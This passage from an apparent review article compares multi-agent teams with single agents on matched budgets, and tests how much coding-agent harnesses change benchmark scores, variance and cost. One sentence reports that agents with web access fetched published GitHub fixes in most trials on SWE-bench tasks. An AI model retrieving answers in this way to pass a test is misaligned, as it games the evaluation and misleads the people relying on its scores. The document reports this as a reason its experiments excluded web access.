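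$$(1-p)\,r\,a - p\,d\,f.$$

If agents start at 80% accuracy, and a round of discussion fixes 20% of their wrong answers and spoils 10% of their right ones, their accuracy falls by 4 points. With a verifier that accepts every good change and a tenth of the bad ones, it rises by 3.2 points instead. Independent samples would also benefit from the verifier, so a fair comparison has to give it to the vote too.

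Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this in a small trial of 80 Python tasks, dividing the requirements among three agents and checking the programs with unit tests. Agents that received real messages produced a working program 8.7 percentage points more often than agents that received placebo messages. The interval ran from 1.3 points worse to 18.8 points better, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive.

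Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes, because their answers are then less correlated. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between answers fell by 0.175, but a mixed vote was only 0.3 points more accurate than a vote within one model. The models also have to be good enough. Wunderlich and colleagues got 67.5% from a mixture-of-agents with three 70B proposers and two 8B proposers over four layers, but 70.1% from three 70B proposers over two layers.

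*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one of the studies in the audit, reports the most favourable figures for mixed debate. A debate that mixed GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, against 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% with Llama alone. In another debate framework, the mixture scored 1.7 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. The study compared the mixed debates with single answers, but not with a vote over independent answers from the same two models, so it can't separate the benefit of discussion from that of using two different models.

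## Does dividing a task among agents pay on the same budget?

In a debate, every agent works on the whole question. Other multi-agent systems split the job, giving each agent its own part, its own context and often its own tools. One agent might read a company's filings while another searches the news. Developers hope that splitting the job will let the agents cover more material and keep irrelevant text out of each agent's context.

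Anthropic's 2025 account of its own research system is a much-cited example of dividing a task among agents. Yang and Shi list it among industry reports of large gains at many times a single agent's token use, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give its figure as 15 times more tokens. Much of such a gain could come from the extra tokens. To measure what dividing the task contributes, researchers have to give a single agent, or several independent ones, the same total number of tokens.

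### Four kinds of team

The first version of Kim and colleagues' study covered 180 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, and the 2026 version covers 260. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tools and task prompts, and ran each model alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
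- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out subtasks to three agents, then checks and combines what they send back, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents exchange findings over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

These are the average success rates for the single agent and the centralised team:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team |
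|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysts' questions) | 50 | 35% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 32% | 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 100 | 63% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 20 | 52% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 100 | 57% | 28% |

The decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). All four teams did much worse on PlanCraft.

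Judging from the logs, the two extremes probably differ because only the financial task had enough separate work for several agents. On a financial question, one agent could study the regulatory news, a second the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for one another. On PlanCraft, the orchestrator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the item. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do.

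### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the systems on reasoning tokens and maximum iterations, but the settings they list look less equal. A single agent could take 10 iterations per task. A centralised team of three agents under an orchestrator could take three iterations per agent in each of five rounds, or 45 in total, not counting the orchestrator's own. Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 46.6% for the single agent and 46.3% for the team, but the single agent achieved 3.1 times as much success per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

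The teams' losses are more convincing than their gains because they used more tokens than the single agents. On PlanCraft, the teams still did worse, so they clearly failed there. The 28-point gain on Finance Agent is harder to interpret, because nobody gave a single agent three times the tokens or chose the best of several single-agent runs.

On Finance Agent, the independent team scored about 20 points higher than the single agent, a relative gain of about 57%, even though its agents never exchanged messages. Most of the centralised team's gain may therefore have come from having three agents rather than from coordinating them. Longer answers may also have helped, since the benchmark marks answers against an expert-written list of points, and three reports joined together are likely to cover more of them.

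### Where the 45% rule comes from

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that extra agents stop paying once a single agent gets about 45% of tasks right. They derived it from a regression, an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and other measurements. Let $z$ be the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average. With everything else fixed, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

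$$0.040 - 0.236\,z.$$

This reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Extra agents should help below that point and do harm above it.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it. The threshold also assumes that everything else stays fixed, which is unrealistic because adding agents changes the amount of coordination and duplicated work, and the equation has separate terms for those.

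The rule depends mainly on the second coefficient, the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. Its p-value, the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero, was initially 0.004. But the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to share its peculiarities. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this with cluster-robust standard errors, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

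They still call the ceiling their most robust finding, citing a coefficient that remained significant after the correction. But that coefficient is for the single agent's score itself. It shows that systems do better where a single agent does well, which is no reason to think that extra agents stop helping there. A different interaction does give the rule some support. Architectures that wasted more work through coordination failures did worse when the single agent was strong, and this result also remained significant after the correction (p = 0.030).

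Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the high and low single-agent scores come from different benchmarks. PlanCraft has a higher single-agent score than Finance Agent, but it is also much harder to divide. With six benchmarks, it is difficult to tell which difference matters.

Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on 16 pairs of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. But each pair had only 20 tasks, so each score could be off by about 20 points. The researchers also counted the best of the four teams each time, which made finding a gain more likely.

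A further test used three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2 scored highest alone and gained least from a team, which fits the rule. But the regression had predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three models, and it didn't do best with any of them.

### A test with customers

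Yang and Shi tried the rule on customer service, using τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. An attempt usually counts as a success if the company's database, or the customer's phone, ends up in the right state. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that was the only one able to use the tools, and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, and gave the team up to four times the output tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation.

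Thirteen pairs of model and domain passed checks for technical faults such as cut-off replies. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 and tied in the other. Over the 12 pairs in the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average, with an interval from 12 to 44. It also cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much in dollars.

The 45% rule made a clear prediction for 12 pairs and got the direction right in 10. In all 10, the single agent scored above 45% and the team lost. Always predicting a win for the single agent would have been right in all 12. The two rules differ only on the two pairs where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, and the team lost those by 13 and 22 points.

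Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for about three-quarters of the average loss, so Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three weakest pairs. They also tested a single agent that drafted and reviewed a plan before every action, under the same token limit as the team:

| Model and domain | Single agent | Team, with limit | Team, no limit | Single agent with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
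| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecoms | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, telecoms | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

Without a limit, the Gemini team caught up with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens in a typical conversation. The planning agent did better than the limited team on both telecoms pairs, so something about dividing the work hurt the team, rather than the planning and reviewing.

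The team also failed at its main purpose of preventing unwarranted changes to the database. Such changes caused 55 failures in 1,950 single-agent conversations and 43 in the same number of team conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. The single agent failed to make a needed change in 126 cases, and the team in 268.

### The planner that couldn't see the tools

Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in their agent team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, which only the database agent had, so it often gave orders that the database agent couldn't carry out as written. Of 2,744 orders to change something, 13% named a tool that didn't exist and 41% were refused or diverted. Only 25% were carried out exactly as issued, although their preregistered plan required 90%.

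They later gave the orchestrator the tool definitions in a small trial, and 13 of 18 orders went through, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. The planning agent in the table had the definitions, so its lead over the team may come from having them rather than from keeping the work in one context. A developer who shares tool definitions among agents, which is easy to do, can't assume a team would lose by 28 points.

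The result also changed with the simulated customer. GPT-5.2 played the customer in the main experiment. When Yang and Shi switched to GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default, the GPT-5-nano airline team went from a tie to a 10-point lead. Most of the change came from the single agent, which fell from 42.7% to 37.3%. The 45% rule predicts a gain at that level. But the interval for the lead runs from 1 to 19 points, the change between the two simulators could be chance, and two Gemini teams still lost with the new customer. The result is a good reason to test any such comparison with more than one simulator.

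### Why a gain seems to shrink as the baseline rises

Yang and Shi prove that a plot of each team's gain against the single agent's score tends to slope downwards even if the two are unrelated, so a downward slope is not enough to confirm the 45% rule.

The single agent's score appears on both axes, because the gain is the team's score minus the single agent's. If the single agent scores 5 points too high by chance on one set of tasks, the point for that set moves 5 points right and 5 points down. If it scores too low by chance, the point moves left and up. Enough of these errors produce a downward slope on their own.

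To put this in symbols, let $p$ be the single agent's true success rate and $e$ the luck in its measured score, so that the score is $p + e$. Let the true gain be $g + \beta p$, where $\beta$ is the relationship that researchers want to find, and let $u$ be the luck in the team's score. The measured gain is then

$$\Delta = g + \beta p + u - e.$$

If the errors are independent, the fitted slope of $\Delta$ on the measured score tends towards

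$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the true success rates and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance due to luck. If true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck one of 10, $\lambda$ is 0.8. With no real relationship at all, the slope is −0.2. An agent that scores 80% would then seem to gain 8 points less from a team than one that scores 40%.

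Running both systems on the same tasks reduces the problem, because they share some of the luck, but doesn't usually remove it. To solve this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain. For the airline tasks, for instance, they used the model's average score in retail and telecoms. Luck in those scores doesn't affect the airline gain, so the slope tends towards a shrunken version of $\beta$. This can hide a real relationship but can't create one, because the slope tends towards zero if $\beta$ is zero.

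With this measure, the slope was −0.41, but its interval ran from −1.51 to 0.68. The experiment therefore can't show whether teams lose more as models improve, although it did find that they lost on average.

Kim and colleagues' regression predicts success rates rather than gains, so the lemma doesn't apply directly to their equation. Their check on 16 pairs is more vulnerable to the problem the lemma describes. With 20 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone. A single agent can therefore score above 45% by luck, which also makes its team look worse by comparison, as the rule predicts.

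### Teams that programs design

Developers can also let software decide how to divide the work. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that do this in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. ADAS and AFlow search for a good workflow in advance by testing candidates on practice problems. MaAS and MAS-Orchestra use a trained controller to choose the steps or agents for each question. DyLAN and MAS-Zero assemble a team while answering.

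The baseline was a vote over five answers from the same model. On BrowseComp-Plus, where dividing a search should help, the vote beat all six designers with three of the models, and all five that ran with the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the designed systems as up to ten times as expensive, but they report a larger gap with GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, where ADAS cost \$832 and the vote cost \$46, a ratio of 18. The ADAS figure includes the search for a workflow, a one-time cost that a company could spread over many questions.

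Some multi-agent systems did beat the vote. On HLE-Maths, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the vote for \$116. MAS-Zero raised this to 38.2% for \$1,288, while MAS-Orchestra reached 37.6% for only \$147. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote by about 4 points with two of the models and cost less. Each of those two leads is only seven questions, so they may not last.

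Even the good results provide little evidence about dividing work. On HLE-Maths, 79% of the agents that MAS-Orchestra selected used debate, and the rest used reflection. Half of the 14 workflows that AFlow produced ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is close to the baseline. In DyLAN, all the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Giving them all the same general role worked as well as making them specialists (54.4% against 53.4%).

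Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a dataset of 588 problems that should suit a team. Each problem has tables of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, with a question such as who could first have reached a given profit. A team can give each investor to a separate agent. The designers beat the vote in only three cases, by 4 to 7 points, at 1.9 to 5 times the cost.

The hand-built system mentioned earlier, which scored 96.5%, did far better on these problems. One agent identified the investors and the target, another found the relevant prices, and a third did the calculations with only those prices in its context. Ordinary Python code passed the work between them and picked the winner.

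| Model | Five-answer vote | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1%, \$170 | 22.6%, \$245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1%, \$15 | 36.1%, \$5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, \$478 | 96.5%, \$555 |

The gain with GPT-5 is far too large for 16% more spending to explain. With GPT-OSS-120B, the system performed better and cost less. GPT-4o made too many mistakes finding prices and doing sums for any division of labour to help.

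But the same people designed the problems and the system, and they wrote the solution steps into the system's code. Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't test a single agent that followed the same steps and used the same code.

### When the split has paid

The two large gains, on Finance Agent and on the share-price problems, came from tasks whose parts the developer could see in advance. Each part needed its own reading, and none had to wait for the others. PlanCraft lacks this structure because each step depends on the one before. Customer service lacks it too, because the customer reveals what the agent needs to know one message at a time. For someone deciding whether to build a team of agents, these features are probably a better guide than whether a single agent scores above or below 45%.

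Parallel search is a less certain case. Kim and colleagues' decentralised team gained only 3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, and it took 3.6 times as many turns as the single agent, averaged over all the benchmarks. The 14-point gains with the two newer Gemini models are more promising, although each is the best of four results on one benchmark. Jwalapuram and colleagues found no gain on the same benchmark, but their single agents scored 64% to 83%, so the set-up was probably much easier. An obvious test would be to compare the team with several independent searches on the same total budget, choosing or combining their answers.

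A team can also be worth paying for if it saves time. Suppose that a job has parts that take $t_1, \dots, t_n$ minutes. One agent working through them needs the sum of these times, while a team needs

$$t_{\text{plan}} + \max(t_1,\dots,t_n) + t_{\text{merge}}.$$

If three searches take ten minutes each, a team that runs them in parallel finishes in 15 minutes, including two minutes of planning and three of merging, while a single agent running them in sequence takes 30. If the searches take 24, three and three minutes, the team finishes in 29 minutes, so the extra compute saves only one minute.

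None of these studies compared how long users had to wait. In Yang and Shi's design, any turn that used a tool took at least two model calls instead of one, which suggests that a team can easily be slower. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools only as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and waiting time.

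## How much of a coding agent's score comes from its harness?

Most coding agents are a single model in a single harness, or scaffold. Vendors advertise their harnesses as better based on small gains. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a vendor that claims a lead of 2.4 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model. To judge such a claim, a buyer needs to know how much the score would change if the vendor reran the old harness.

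### How far a score moves when nothing changes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero.

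Agents work in many steps, so a tiny early difference can decide the outcome. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework, before the wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second fixed the bug.

When an agent is rerun, it solves some tasks it failed before and fails some it solved, and many of these changes cancel out in the average. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite that scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run, so the set of solved tasks changed far more than the score did.

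Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many runs a comparison needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs for the difference to reach statistical significance four times in five. With a typical $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, that means nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

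### What a comparison on the same tasks can detect

Most researchers can't afford nine runs, but they can compare two harnesses task by task. Suppose both harnesses run the same model on the same $n$ tasks, and $b$ is the number of tasks that only the first solves and $c$ the number that only the second solves. The difference in pass rate is $(b-c)/n$. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect it.

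Let $q = (b+c)/n$ be the share of tasks with differing outcomes, which Liu and Han call the flip rate. If the harnesses are equally good, each flipped task is as likely to favour one as the other. The lead $b-c$ is then the sum of $qn$ coin tosses worth +1 or −1, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{qn}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the standard error of the difference:

$$\frac{\sqrt{qn}}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

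With a flip rate of 13% and 445 tasks, the standard error is 1.7 points. An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the test would miss it half the time. For the test to detect it four times in five, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.8 points. Liu and Han's exact calculation, which uses a flip rate of 14%, gives 5.2 points.

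On 45 tasks, the same formula requires a difference of 15 points. A 13% flip rate gives about six flips, so even if all six favoured one harness, its lead would be only 13 points. Six flips out of six would go the same way by chance 3% of the time, which is just low enough for significance, but five out of five would do so 6% of the time, which is too high. The number of flips also varies from run to run, so Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks has at most a 62% chance of detecting a difference of any size at this flip rate.

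If 13% of outcomes flip between two runs of 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points for a single run, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues measured in reruns on SWE-bench Verified.

### Reruns as a yardstick

Liu and Han compared three harnesses as their makers ship them. mini-SWE-agent gives the model one shell tool and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, send much longer instructions, and compress the conversation when it gets too long. Liu and Han ran seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in all three harnesses. They also reran every model with nothing changed, and did this in all three harnesses for five of the models.

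They separated out the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators judged to need more than an hour, where a harness should matter most. Four of the models also attempted the remaining tasks, and 445 of those could be scored. The agents had no web access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials.

On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same harness changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. The agents' edits followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two trials changed exactly the same files, reruns averaged 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74.

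If each harness suited certain tasks, it should win on the same tasks when the runs are repeated. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, only one of two harnesses solved a task in the first run, and only one solved it in the second. It was the same harness both times in only five of those cases. When they compared the two models in the same harness instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases.

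Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good, because the flips might all favour one side. The pass rates on the larger task set address that directly. Where Liu and Han ran a harness twice, the table gives both results:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
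| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Each of the four models allows three pairwise comparisons between harnesses, or 12 in all. In eight of the 12, the 90% interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though mini-SWE-agent has just one tool. Opposite effects of a few points on different models could cancel out in this average.

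The DeepSeek column shows why reruns are useful. In the first run, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which would have counted as significant if a paper had reported only that run. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

The results were similar outside bug fixing, though Liu and Han tested this mainly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

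### A loss on one model and a lead on another

OpenCode had a real disadvantage with Qwen3.8-27B, scoring 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger task set. The likely cause is a limit on response length. When a response hit the limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its trials ended on a cut-off response. Of those, 33 failed.

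The cut-off responses probably explain only part of the deficit. When Liu and Han excluded every task on which either harness had hit a limit or lost a trial to a technical fault, the deficit fell by about half, to between 3 and 5 points. They also reran OpenCode on 73 affected tasks with a higher limit, and it passed 99 of 146 trials instead of 86, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

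With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness, OpenCode, had the largest lead in the study. It solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. The lead was 14 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26). The evidence for it is weaker than for the loss, because the lead is based on 45 tasks and is the largest of 21 differences between harnesses. On the other 445 tasks, OpenCode's lead with the same model was under 2 points.

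The two results still make it risky to assume that a harness ranking for one model holds for another. Bjarnason and colleagues' data contain an even clearer reversal. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one, while Qwen3-32B averaged 16.4% in the minimal harness and 23.9% in R2E-Gym. With ten runs of each, neither gap is due to random variation between runs. But the minimal harness allowed 500 tool calls per task and R2E-Gym allowed 100, so the lower limit may explain part of Devstral-2's drop.

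### What the harness does to the bill

Harnesses differed more in cost than in pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.0 with HY4-Preview, 1.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 1.08 with Claude Opus 5.5.

Liu and Han trace these differences to three causes. A harness sends a preamble, made up of its instructions and tool definitions, with every call. It also decides how much of the earlier conversation to keep and resend, and it affects how many steps the model takes. These are the figures for GLM-5.3-Flash:

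| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, tokens per step | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| All input, tokens per step | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
| Steps per task | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Input tokens per task | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Cost per task, first run (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Hard tasks solved, two runs | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |

Claude Code's large preamble accounts for less than a quarter of its input. Most of the rest is conversation history, which seems to include the model's earlier reasoning. The extra token use didn't detectably increase the number of tasks solved.

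A simple approximation shows why a light harness can still be expensive. Let $P$ be the input to the first call, $g$ the number of tokens that each step adds to the history, and $S$ the number of steps. If the harness never compresses the history, the total input is

$$SP + g\,\frac{S(S-1)}{2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps per task and added about 1,308 tokens per step, while mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added about 1,037. First calls measured with GLM-5.3-Flash were about 17,100 tokens for Claude Code and 1,400 for mini-SWE-agent. With those sizes, the formula gives 8.8 million input tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent. The total for mini-SWE-agent is higher, despite its much smaller preamble, because it took more steps.

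Caching softened the effect on price, and the two harnesses cost almost the same per task with this model (0.98 and 1.02 yuan).

Liu and Han also tried comparing the harnesses on a matched budget. They took the first DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run, in which all three had passed almost 83% of tasks, and counted any trial with more than about 7,900 output tokens as failed. Claude Code then scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Claude Code usually writes the least and mini-SWE-agent the most. The agents weren't told about the limit, so the scores mainly measure how much each one normally writes.

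Some features of a harness seem to affect cost without affecting success. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in each of three ordinary runs of Claude Code. It solved 34 without the shell, 36 and 37 in two runs without the file-editing tools, and 34 with a release from a year earlier. The old release cost \$0.73 per task, less than half as much as the new one, largely because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default.

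### Studies that report larger effects

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK), with one attempt at each of 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses. The interval for that largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, and the smaller gaps could easily be chance. They report a much larger effect on token use per solved task, which changing the harness can multiply by 40.

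The factor of 40 is also doubtful. It compares OpenCode with Goose, which reported 28,142 tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Goose solved about half the tasks and took 18 turns on average, so it reported roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is too few to hold the instructions, tool definitions and a growing conversation, so Goose's counter probably left out much of the input. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause, though they consider the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which both reported full totals, differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

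*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports this suspicion. It ran ten models in seven harnesses, including Goose and OpenCode, and recorded all the tokens that passed through the providers' interfaces. Depending on the model, Goose used between 0.25 and 1.3 times as many tokens as OpenCode.

Yao and colleagues' 274 general tasks cover office work, data handling and software, and unfinished tasks earn partial credit. Nine of the ten models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The gap for Qwen3.8-27B was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

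Part of that gap arises because Qwen repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, whereas other models read the files through the shell. But those calls appeared in only 33 of the 261 Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, too few to explain a 39-point gap. In other runs, Qwen identified what to do but kept revisiting the details without writing a plan or carrying it out.

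The smaller gaps are harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. The best and worst of seven runs would differ even if the harnesses were identical. On 274 pass-or-fail tasks with a flip rate of 13%, that difference would average about 4 points. This is only a rough guide, because partial credit usually makes scores steadier. Still, it suggests that a gap of 5 points might be mostly noise and that one of 9.5 probably isn't.

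Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a harness for each model improves results on new tasks. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then scored those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by less than 0.15 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The choice may therefore matter more to someone who can't use partly finished work.

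The most striking gaps between harnesses involve current frontier models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, a lean harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Claude therefore led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI.

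Li and colleagues scored only one run of each combination, but chance probably doesn't explain Claude's loss of 17 tasks. Even if 30 of the 63 outcomes had flipped, the standard deviation of the difference would be $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5 tasks. Chance could much more easily explain the 5-task lead over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands.

One cause is that PI's shell has no time limit by default. Across this benchmark and another, 34 runs got stuck in a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, so it rarely needed the harness to set them. Cut-off responses mattered here too. PI ends the run when a response hits the output limit, while a harness called openJiuwen asks the model to continue. Of 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 earned at least some credit.

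Public leaderboards contain gaps of a similar size. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. Leaderboard entries can also differ in settings and effort, and part of a gap may reflect how carefully someone connected the harness to the benchmark.

### Is the harness or the model more important?

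Two studies answer this question in opposite ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Gap between harnesses |
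|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Gap between models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

They report that, across the grid, the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. Variance squares the differences, which makes the imbalance look bigger. The average gap was 10 percentage points between harnesses and 3.5 between models, a ratio of 2.9.

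Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reach the opposite conclusion using 54 benchmarks. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's own harness and in a shared one called Terminus-2, with three trials per task. They fitted a regression that adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty. The estimated model effects spanned 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point span of the harness effects.

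The two studies mostly agree about the size of the harness effect. Shi and colleagues' 8.7 points is close to the 8.5 points that Zhang and colleagues found for two of their three models. Their ratios differ because of the models they chose. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4), so the choice of model could account for little of the difference in results. Shi and colleagues deliberately included models of very different strength, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

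The other studies fit the same explanation. This table gives the spread in points when only the harness or only the model changes:

| Study | Models | Spread between harnesses | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, of near-equal strength | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 5 to 9.5 | 11 to 15 in six harnesses, 19 in Goose |
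| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | 6 to 27 | 43 to 54 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, weak to strong | 8.7 | 45.1 |

The spread between harnesses is usually 5 to 13 points, apart from a few bad pairings. The spread between models is 2.5 to 54 points, depending on which models the researchers included. The percentage of an agent's score that comes from its harness therefore depends on the models and harnesses tested, and adding a weak model would change it.

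The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. Zhang and colleagues built three versions of one design to differ in how they handle context, errors and checking. The minimal version passes on raw error messages, never retries a failed tool and doesn't check the final patch. The full version checks each step and can go back to an earlier state. Liu and Han compared finished products whose makers had already dealt with many such problems. One of these, mini-SWE-agent, is also very simple but kept up with the others, so having few features wasn't itself a handicap in their study.

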